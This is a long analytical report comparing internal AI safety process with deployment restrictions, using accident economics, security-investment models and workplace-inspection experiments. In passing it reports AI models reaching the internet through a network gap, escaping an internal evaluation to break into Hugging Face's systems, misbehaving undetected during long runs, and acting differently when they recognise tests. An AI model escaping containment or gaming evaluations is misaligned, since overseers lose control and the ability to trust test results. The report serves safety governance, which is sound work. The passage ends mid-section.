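# Internal Safety Process or Deployment Decisions: Which Reduces More Risk for the Money

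## The two ways to spend on safety, and how to compare them

An organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) can lower the risk of harm in two ways. It can work more carefully, by adding reviews, tests, monitoring and audits, or it can change what it deploys, by holding a system back, offering it to fewer people, forbidding certain uses or withdrawing it. Both cost money. The choice matters most for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, but a hospital or bank that buys AI faces it too. No study has compared the two inside an AI company, so any answer has to draw on economic theory, experiments in other fields and companies' own disclosures.

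Internal process means the procedures an organisation runs on its own work to find or contain risk. A developer might have a "red team" attack a new model to find its weaknesses, run a monitor that checks the model's actions and raises alarms, or require formal sign-off before launch. A hospital that licenses software for reading X-rays might test it on its own past scans, audit its errors every month and have a radiologist read a sample of scans again. Process overhead is the staff, money and computing power these procedures use, plus the delay they cause.

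A deployment decision is a choice about whether to use a system, who may use it and for what, what it can access, and when to withdraw it. The developer might sell a model only to vetted security firms, deny it access to the internet, or cancel the release. The hospital might let the software sort the queue of scans but never clear a patient, use it only for adults, or decide not to buy it. Economists who study accidents make a similar distinction between care (how carefully someone does something) and activity level (how much or how widely they do it). Internal process mostly increases care, while deployment decisions mostly change the activity level.

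Buyers and developers do not have the same options. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes between developers, the services that run models, the organisations that offer AI applications to end users, and the users themselves, and asks governments to make each of them secure the systems it controls. A hospital, for example, can test a model but usually cannot retrain it. If it finds a fault, it can complain to the supplier, add human checks, or use the software less.

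### One model, three stages

This report follows OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, in dividing a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is use by the organisation's own staff or in its own operations. External deployment makes the system available to customers or the public. OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

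During research, OpenAI's model trains and runs tests in isolation. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists three nested barriers: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine around the sandbox, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI relies on barriers and monitoring at this stage because it does not yet trust alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically halts the job and pages the security team. Staff can also order a stop through a central "Control Room", which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

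A fast off switch helps only once somebody decides to use it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a gap in the network's address system. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

In internal deployment, the model leaves isolation. Employees use it for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The review before this stage tests alignment and "monitorability", which is how easily overseers can tell what the model is doing. Some tests replay records of past coding sessions. Once staff have access, OpenAI monitors everything the model does, and by default an automated reviewer judges risky actions in OpenAI's coding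 tool and returns them to the employee. Stopping the model now means interrupting a session or taking access away from colleagues who depend on it.

External deployment opens the model to people outside the company, some of whom want to use it to do harm. Before release, OpenAI runs further evaluations and automated attacks, publishes the results in a "system card", and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also reviews the alarms from the internal stage. After release, it investigates suspicious accounts and gives only vetted users access to some of its strongest cyber and biology capabilities. Widening access in steps, with a check before each one, is called staged release.

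OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Under this framework, the group advises the people who have stopping authority, the power to delay, restrict or cancel a deployment, but does not have that authority itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so the details may have changed, though the advisory group and the board committee both reappear in the November account.

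### How a review lowers risk

A review can reduce risk by finding a defect that somebody then fixes or by changing a deployment decision. A review that could do neither is a waste of money, however thorough it is. But one that finds nothing wrong may still have been worth paying for if a bad result would have changed something. People who expect a review may also fix defects before the reviewer sees them.

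A little arithmetic makes the point sharper. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. Let *p* be the probability that a system has a defect that will cause a serious loss, and *L* the size of that loss. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of serious defects that the review catches, and *a* the share of caught defects on which the organisation acts, by a repair or a restriction that works. Then:

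expected harm averted = *p* × *d* × *a* × *L*

Organisations like to improve the detection rate, *d*, by adding tests and testers. But the share of expected harm a review averts is *d* multiplied by the chance of follow-up. A review that catches 90% of defects but has a 10% chance of follow-up averts 9% of the expected harm, less than the 40% averted by one that catches 40% of defects and always gets a response.

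A company can use both routes on the same model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited staff use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, which stopped the exposure at once. It then built new tests from the failures, retrained the model, and added monitoring, which allowed it to restore limited access.

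As early as 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* included among its proposed initial safety standards that assessments should inform release decisions. The UK government asked developers, in its early guidance *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, to set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if the matching safeguards were missing. Developers now write such commitments into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that name dangerous capabilities and describe how the company will test for them and what it will do when a model has them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one.

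These frameworks vary most in whether they set conditions for halting deployment or development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them. All twelve contain commitments to safeguards on deployed models and some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development; six do both, and Cohere's does neither. A written condition does not guarantee a halt, and companies can revise their policies. But without any halting condition, a framework's evaluations can reduce risk only through the repair route.

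A safety case ties the safety process more closely to the decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The burden of proof is on the developer, which must wait until it has shown why it may proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

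### What each side costs, and what the next unit buys

The costs of internal process are easier to see than those of deployment decisions. Reviewers and engineers draw salaries, monitors use computing power, and other staff have to wait. Monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored workload, according to an estimate in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing most of the risk work before the final training run, when it burdens the project least.

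Restrictions need few staff and can appear to cost nothing in a safety budget, but the developer gives up whatever the system would have earned, and users lose whatever good it would have done them. Delay can also drive customers to competitors, as Inc. Russia noted in its report on an Axios investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. When OpenAI called for common industry standards in November 2026, it cited the competitive disadvantage of having paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

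Training pauses are hard to classify because nothing has reached a user yet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Such a delay belongs with deployment decisions because the developer does less and loses time. Any engineering work done during the delay counts as internal safety process.

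The two kinds of spending can be compared by their yield, which is the expected harm averted per unit of cost. Cost includes delay and lost benefits as well as money. Harm should include losses to people outside the company, because a company that counts only its own losses will undervalue safety measures.

The choice of where to spend next should depend on marginal yield, the yield of the next unit of spending alone. Average yield over all spending so far can mislead badly. In an example with invented numbers, a system carries an expected harm of $10 million. Each review costs $1 million and catches 60% of the remaining defects, and the developer fixes everything it catches. The developer could instead forbid one risky use that brings in $0.5 million of benefit and accounts for half of whatever expected harm remains at any point.

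| Step | Cost ($m) | Expected harm averted ($m) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second review | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Third review | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Forbidding the risky use, after two reviews | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| The same, if half of that use moves elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The three reviews together avert $9.36 million for $3 million, an average yield of 3.1, but the third review costs more than it saves, so the average is a poor guide to whether to order more. After two reviews, the restriction is the better buy unless users take the risky use to another supplier. The part of the use that moves is called displacement, and in the last row it makes the restriction a loss.

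The order of spending also matters. Forbidding the use before any review would have averted $5 million, a yield of 10, because the reviews would not yet have removed any of the harm. The yield of either kind of spending therefore depends on what the organisation has already done. The example probably also overstates the value of the later reviews, because it assumes that each one catches its 60% independently, whereas real reviewers share tools and blind spots.

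### Harm before release

So far a deployment decision has mostly meant a decision about release, but for frontier developers that is too late to start. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper argues that the most advanced systems will appear there first, possibly with fewer safeguards than public versions, and that companies will apply them to their most valuable work, including the research that produces the next model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that testing before release does not catch a model that misbehaves in training or internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no release decision involved.

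Refusing to release a model therefore prevents only the harm that would have come through outside users. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic told Axios the same thing, that withholding a model from the public does not by itself make it safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly accounts for this. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model at its "High" level, and during development for one at "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

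The decisions that matter at this stage are smaller and more frequent than a launch, such as which employees get the model, whether it can write to the code base, and whether it may run overnight without supervision. Stix and colleagues found that governance of these choices was apparently absent in 2025. They proposed tiered access for staff, tests for scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own goals) before internal use, and two dedicated bodies, an oversight board and a team to supervise day-to-day use. They also reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that "deploy" in most of them could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Since then, at least OpenAI has started reviewing models before staff use them. The blogger thezvi observed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's controls on internal use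 of those models resemble its controls on outside users.

Restricting internal use lowers productivity and also makes it harder to find a model's faults before release. The faults of the long-running model described above appeared only when employees began to work with it. A developer that banned all internal use might not discover such faults until customers had the model. This favours narrow, closely watched use over a ban or unrestricted use, though how narrow is hard to say without knowing how much damage the model could do before someone stops it.

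### Why nobody can simply measure the yields

Serious harms are rare, which makes it hard to measure whether a safety procedure reduces them. Suppose one deployment in a hundred ends in serious harm, and a new procedure halves that rate. By a standard sample-size calculation (5% significance, 80% power), detecting the effect would take about 4,700 deployments with the procedure and as many without. No frontier developer releases that many models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, and describes using AI agents to search for them. Tests are an imperfect substitute for experience, since models may recognise them as tests. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about what would satisfy a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although models that scored better in testing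 still tended to behave better in practice.

Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, but not how many workweeks that was. Readers therefore can't tell how large the increase was or compare its cost with the harm averted. Outside assessors could fill some of the gap if they had enough access. OpenAI brought in staff from four organisations in November 2026. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI expects the access to deepen.

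The two are also hard to compare because developers tend to change everything at once, which is reasonable in an emergency. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Over the same period it tightened isolation, removed vulnerable shared services and widened its monitoring. If incidents become less frequent, an outsider will not know how much of the decline came from the new procedures and how much from running fewer risky workloads. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to introduce a control in some research groups before others, hold their workloads steady, and publish the incident counts for both sets of groups.

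## What economic theory and safety engineering predict

There have been so few serious failures that the comparison has to start from theory. Economists worked out the main trade-offs decades ago for road accidents and the development of wild land, and safety engineers have a ranking of safety measures that grew out of industrial work. Much of this theory isn't about AI, but the choices are similar enough for it to be useful.

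### Care per use and number of uses

The distinction between care and activity level comes from the economics of accident law. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared legal rules by how well they lead people to reduce accident losses. In a simple version of his model, somebody who runs a risky activity chooses the number of uses, *n*, and the spending on care for each use, *x*, to make this as large as possible:

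net benefit = *B*(*n*) − *n* × [*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*]

*B*(*n*) is the total benefit of the uses, *p*(*x*) is the probability that one use ends in an accident, and *L* is the loss if it does. More care lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The term in square brackets is the full cost of a single use, including both spending on care and the remaining expected harm.

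The best choice meets two conditions. Spending on care should rise until the last dollar per use lowers expected harm by one dollar (−*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1). The number of uses should rise until the benefit of the last one equals the spending on its care plus the expected harm that remains despite that care (*B*′(*n*) = *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*).

Under a negligence rule, injurers pay only if they took too little care. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that courts look at how fast someone drives but not how much. A careful driver therefore owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and takes every trip that is worth more to them than the expense and effort of driving carefully. Shavell's example is someone who goes for a drive on a whim, even though the trip puts pedestrians at some risk.

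An example with invented numbers shows how much this can cost. Suppose an accident costs 100, and spending *x* on care per use lowers its probability to 0.04/(1 + *x*). The first use is worth almost 10, and each further use is worth 0.1 less than the one before. The best level of care is 1 per use, which halves the probability from 4% to 2% and leaves an expected harm of 2. Each use therefore costs 3 in total, so operators should stop at 70 uses, when the last one is worth 3. Operators who spend 1 on care but pay nothing for accidents continue to 90 uses, which lowers the net benefit from 245 to 225.

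Shavell showed that courts that cannot control the level of activity should usually demand more than the efficient level of care, partly because the expense discourages use. Here the best such standard, about 1.24 per use, would recover only 2.3 of the lost 20. A tax of 2 on each use, the kind of supplement Shavell suggested, would recover all of it.

A company can make the same mistake internally. If a launch committee asks only whether a team completed the required reviews, and no team pays for the remaining harm out of its budget, teams will follow the procedures and deploy too much. Extra procedures discourage a few launches by making each one more expensive, but a limit on uses reduces deployment more directly.

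Strict liability, under which injurers pay for all the harm they cause, corrects both how carefully they act and how much they engage in the activity when only they can affect the risk. Taxi firms, for example, would raise fares to cover compensation for the pedestrians their drivers hit, and people would take fewer taxis. Courts generally reserve this rule for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to the requirement that the activity be uncommon. That requirement would be a problem for AI, since strict liability could stop applying to a system once it became widely used.

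The problem is smaller when the victims are customers who know the risk. Diners who know how often a restaurant causes food poisoning weigh that risk along with the price of a meal, and eat out less. People who aren't customers can't make that choice, and customers who underestimate the risk buy too much. A developer's own limits on use should therefore matter most where outsiders bear the harm or buyers cannot judge the risk.

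The formula fits AI imperfectly because a driver takes care on every trip, whereas a developer pays for most of a pre-release review once, however many people use the model. If *x* is the total cost of the review, the condition for care becomes −*n* × *p*′(*x*) × *L* = 1, so a wider release justifies a larger review. Monitoring is closer to the driver's case because its cost grows with use.

In the formula, harm also rises in proportion to use. This is about right for driving. According to *Sharing Residual Liability*, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is roughly ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000. But a single copy of an AI that escapes its sandbox could do damage far beyond its intended users, so cutting the number of users by 90% might cut the expected harm by much less than that.

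### What a review is worth

A developer that pays for a review is buying information. The value of that information is how much it improves the developer's decision.

In another example with invented numbers, a system has a 10% chance of a serious defect. Broad use brings a benefit of 15 and loses 100 if the system is defective. Restricted use, perhaps by vetted customers only, brings 9 and loses 20. A review costs 1, catches 70% of defects and raises false alarms on 5% of sound systems. An alarm stops the deployment, and nobody attempts a repair.

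Without a review, broad use is worth 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 5 and restricted use is worth 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A review raises an alarm in 11.5% of cases (7% real, 4.5% false). The developer deploys in the other 88.5%, including the 3% of cases in which the review misses a defect. Review followed by broad use is worth 0.885 × 15 − 0.03 × 100 − 1, or about 9.3.

| Choice | Net value | If both losses are 3 times as large | If both losses are 10 times as large |
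|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad use, no review | 5 | −15 | −85 |
| Restricted use, no review | 7 | 3 | −11 |
| Review with stopping authority, then broad use | 9.3 | 3.3 | −17.7 |
| Review with stopping authority, then restricted use | 6.4 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Review without stopping authority, then broad use | 4 | −16 | −86 |

With the original losses, the best choice is a review with stopping authority, followed by broad use if the result is clean. An alarm raises the chance of a defect from 10% to about 61%. Broad use would then lose 46 on average, so stopping is better. A clean result lowers the chance to 3.4%. Without stopping authority, the same review produces the same information but reduces the value from 5 to 4.

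The review's value depends on the alternative. After its fee, it adds 4.3 compared with unreviewed broad use, but only 2.3 compared with restricted use, which a sensible developer would choose if no review were available. If the developer is going to restrict the system anyway, the review loses 0.6, because the restriction has already removed most of the harm that an alarm could prevent.

Fairly small changes in the inputs reverse the ranking. If the detection rate is below about 43%, restriction alone beats review plus broad use. The same happens if the review catches 70% of defects but managers act on fewer than about 57% of its alarms. If they act on fewer than 19%, the developer would do better to skip the review and deploy broadly. If the chance of a defect is below about 3%, the review isn't worth its fee, and if it is above about 20%, restricting the system is the better choice even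 after a clean result.

The size of the loss matters most. A review removes a fixed share of the defects, so the 30% it misses do more harm as losses grow. If both losses are more than about 2.2 times their original size, review plus restriction beats review plus broad use. At ten times the original losses, review plus restriction is the only form of deployment with a positive value, because it leaves 6% of the expected harm of unreviewed broad use. Beyond about 11.6 times, the developer should not deploy.

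The example understates the value of reviews in one respect, since developers often repair what a review finds. If the developer could spend 3 after every alarm to fix or clear the system and then deploy it broadly, the review option would rise from 9.3 to about 10.7. The example also favors restriction, because it ignores displacement and assumes that vetted customers stay within their permitted uses. A real failure would also change the estimates, especially the chance of a defect.

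### The hierarchy of hazard controls

Safety engineers also favour reducing exposure, but they reach that conclusion by asking which protections keep working. The hierarchy of hazard controls, a standard tool of workplace safety, ranks measures in five levels. The AI examples in the table are rough analogies and are not part of the hierarchy itself.

| Level, from most to least preferred | Workplace example | Possible AI counterpart |
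|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Bring work at height down to the ground | Do not deploy the system for the dangerous use |
| Substitution | Use a material with larger particles | Use a weaker or more specialised model |
| Engineering controls | Draw off fumes through a fume hood | Cut the model off from the internet |
| Administrative controls | Train staff, put up warnings, do roadworks at night | Require reviews, sign-offs and rules for staff |
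| Personal protective equipment | Wear a respirator | Have each user check the output |

Elimination ranks above administrative procedures because it does not depend on anyone's behaviour afterwards. If work at height is moved to the ground, for example, nobody has to remember a harness. A procedure works only if people know it, have time for it and follow it every time. If staff carry out a check 99% of the time, they will miss it about five times in 500, and the chance of at least one miss is over 99%. Administrative controls also leave the hazard in place, so a lapse exposes people to the full hazard.

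The ranking does not exactly match the division between internal process and deployment decisions. Refusing a use is elimination, but a sandbox is an engineering control that developers run as part of their internal process. By this ranking, a well-built sandbox deserves more trust than another sign-off. Engineering controls can also fail, as OpenAI's network controls did on 20 September 2026, and the developer then depends on people to stop the work.

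Engineers rank substitution below elimination partly because a substitute can bring new hazards. But eliminating a system often means substituting something else for it. A hospital that withdraws its X-ray software still has X-rays to read, and if it gives them to tired radiologists, it may miss more tumours than before. The risk of using a system should therefore be compared with the risk of whatever people will do instead.

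Some work cannot be done without the hazard. Builders who remove asbestos cannot avoid it, and a security firm that wants an AI system to find holes in software needs one that could also help an attacker. Safety agencies therefore treat the hierarchy as a general guide to the most reliable feasible measure rather than a fixed rule. The hierarchy also ranks measures by reliability without counting the benefits lost by using them. In the worked example, not deploying is the most reliable option but gives up a net value of 9.3.

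### How much to spend on protection

The hierarchy ranks the options but does not set a budget. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb modelled how much a firm should invest to protect a given set of information. They found that, in a wide range of cases, it should spend at most about 37% of the loss it would expect without protection. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both were professors, summarized their advice as generally spending only a small fraction of the expected loss.

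The 37% comes from diminishing returns. Suppose that spending *z* reduces an expected loss of *E* to *E* × e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well the spending works. The firm should stop when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which happens at *z* = ln(*kE*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*kE*)/(*kE*), which is at most 1/e, or about 37%. At that maximum, the firm spends 37% of the expected loss to remove 63% of it. The share is smaller when protection works badly, because little of it is worth buying, and when it works very well, because a little is enough.

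Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, because extra spending may barely help where a breach is almost certain. Under their model, the firm should then spend little and accept the loss, but it can also take the information offline, which is a deployment decision. They derived the 37% limit for a fixed level of exposure. If a developer halves the expected loss by restricting a system, the most it should spend on protecting what remains also halves.

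A catastrophic loss breaks several of the assumptions behind the limit. One, set out in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016), is that the loss falls on the firm. For example, a company worth $1 billion with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm can lose no more than its $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million and its limit is $3.7 million. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, which gives a limit of $370 million.

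The model also works with averages, which suit a firm that faces many moderate losses and survives them all. An average is a poor guide to a loss that would destroy the company, or much beyond it, because no later gains could make up for it. To use the model, the firm also has to know the probability of a loss and how fast spending reduces it, but it can only guess at both for a kind of failure that has never happened.

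Returns may not diminish smoothly either. Containment that is 90% complete may give almost no protection against a model that looks for gaps. If a barrier costs 90 and removes an expected loss of 100, but only once it is finished, a firm should buy it even though it costs 90% of the expected loss. Later mathematical work confirmed that relaxing one of Gordon and Loeb's conditions can push the right level of spending towards 100% of the expected loss. The 37% figure is a reasonable check on routine security budgets, but it is a bad reason to cap spending on preventing a catastrophe.

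### The value of waiting

The calculations so far treat deployment as a single decision, but a developer can often wait, and waiting has extra value when harm is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building. If the government may learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has extra value, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker.

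Economists use the term quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, so delaying without learning anything only postpones the benefits.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example could wait a year, giving up 4 of the 15 in benefits, and would then know for certain whether the system was defective. Deploying broadly now is worth 5, while waiting is worth 9.9, a 90% chance of the remaining 11. A developer who overlooked what the wait would reveal would value waiting at just 1 (11 less the expected loss of 10) and would launch now. The quasi-option value is 8.9, the difference between these two values of waiting.

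If the developer could withdraw a defective system after a year, when only 20 of the 100 in losses had occurred, launching at once would be worth 11.9, more than waiting. A developer that spends money on making a deployment reversible can therefore be somewhat less cautious about starting it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology such as generative AI that can spread through every sector of the economy. The technology raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Society becomes more optimistic with each year without a disaster. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where damage would be smallest and to extend adoption as confidence grows, slowly at first and then faster.

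In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% probability that the disaster is coming and, if it is, an expected arrival time of 20 years. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes this long because years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety, and 20 of them lower the 20% probability only to about 8%.

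If the technology grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption in the model because the technology's potential damage grows with its capabilities. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds when the damage would exceed the technology's benefits, but faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than that.

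Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because others bear part of the harm, which is also why Shavell's careful drivers drive too much. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, since a use that is disastrous for society can be profitable for the firm. A uniform tax would slow every sector without changing which adopts first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen can improve on leaving firms alone. They add that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or other means prevent misuse. An effective internal safety process would prevent misuse, so part of its return would come from allowing wider deployment.

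How much caution this justifies depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives over time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same assumption about AI, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms appear only through use, and appear sooner when use is wider.

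Suppose that, in Gans's two-period model, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology does damage of 5 in each, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If use reveals the harm and society can then withdraw the technology, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 32%. (The January 2024 draft gives a higher threshold because of a sign error in its formula.) If society cannot withdraw the technology, immediate full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below about 12%, and at 20% it is best to start at half scale.

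Both kinds of learning happen with AI. Tests and research can find some faults before anyone uses a model, but OpenAI's staff found others in its long-running model only by working with it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The cap gives the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the firm privately knows and however little it cares about harm to others. If a firm scales up more slowly than the cap allows, the guarantee still holds, because going slower keeps open the option of halting.

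A speed limit of this kind supports staged release in theory, but only if each stage produces evidence and someone is ready to stop. Hanemann (1989) also warned in *Information and the concept of option value* that some results about option value need changing when the decision-maker can choose any scale instead of all or nothing, so the simple case for waiting does not automatically apply to a small first step.

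*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In this analysis, slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of danger. But it also keeps the lab at each level for longer, with an AI model that could cause a catastrophe in any month.

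In Gan's baseline, the lab shifts computing power from customers to safety work and does most of the extra work early. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress. The shift cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a more optimistic version. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point. Nearly all the reduction in this model comes from extra safety work and little from slowing down, the reverse of what one might expect from Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

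The result depends on how the lab already divides its computing power. If capability research takes more than about 64%, it becomes the cheaper source of computing power for additional safety work. One frontier lab's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of computing costs going to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan describes the probabilities as products of risk judgments, not estimates. They follow from assumptions about how much safety research lowers the danger, which is what a developer would want to know.

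### The missing numbers

None of these models gives the real detection rate of an AI safety review or the real size of the losses. In the worked example, all that matters about the detection rate is whether it is above or below 43%, but even that is unknown for reviews of frontier models. A developer could estimate the rate by planting known defects and counting how many its reviewers find. The estimate would probably be too high, because people plant the kinds of defect they already know about. It also wouldn't show how often managers act on what reviewers report.

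Losses are harder to estimate because the worst ones have not happened. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values in their model. They arrived at their 20% chance of disaster by taking the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubling it to account for less severe misuses. In the worked example, a developer that knew the losses only to within a factor of three could not tell whether to allow broad or restricted use after a clean review.

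## Controlled experiments on inspections, audits and human review

Researchers in other fields have measured the effects of reviews and other safety procedures by comparing workplaces, factories and hospitals that adopted one with similar ones that did not. In some studies, a lottery decided which sites adopted the procedure. This is the most reliable method because any other differences between the groups should then be due to chance. None of these studies took place inside an AI company, and nearly all test procedures rather than decisions about what to deploy.

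### Random inspections of workplaces

The effect of workplace inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit after something has gone wrong. Inspected firms start with more injuries than others, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year whether or not anyone inspects.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Relative to the comparison firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from the model's logarithmic scale, run from about 2% to 16%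 for injuries and from about 8% to 40% for costs.

The study is a little less experimental than its title suggests, because the researchers chose the comparison firms themselves. They didn't have the full list from which the agency had drawn, so they matched firms by industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study under the same title and, for this reason, classed the design as nonexperimental and rated the causal evidence as moderate. It added that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference less likely.

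The researchers measured injuries by workers' compensation claims, since inspections don't change anyone's reasons for filing them. They didn't use the injury logs that employers keep for the regulator, because inspectors who find gaps in a log make the firm record more injuries. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the regulator fined a few of them for poor records. When AI developers widen their monitoring, the number of recorded incidents may likewise rise simply because the developers see more of them.

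In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) estimated very roughly that one inspection saves $230,000 in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings over five years. He applied the 26% reduction to all the costs of injury. Using the 9.4% reduction instead gives about $83,000.

Calculating a yield from this would also require knowing what employers spent fixing the problems inspectors found. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales, but their interval for sales runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so they could have missed a substantial cost. Their method also leaves out firms that became safer because they feared an inspection, so they could have missed a benefit too.

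A later study of federal inspections, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), found an effect of about the same size. It used a programme that allocated some inspections at random, and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. The programme covered workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate, according to the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, so there were many injuries to prevent. The regulator could still have prevented up to twice as many by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well.

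### Better audits or more inspections

Two experiments with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India, tested ways to improve enforcement. One changed private auditors' incentives, and the other increased the number of government inspections.

Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly emissions audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and an audit could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, less than it cost to take the readings properly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it.

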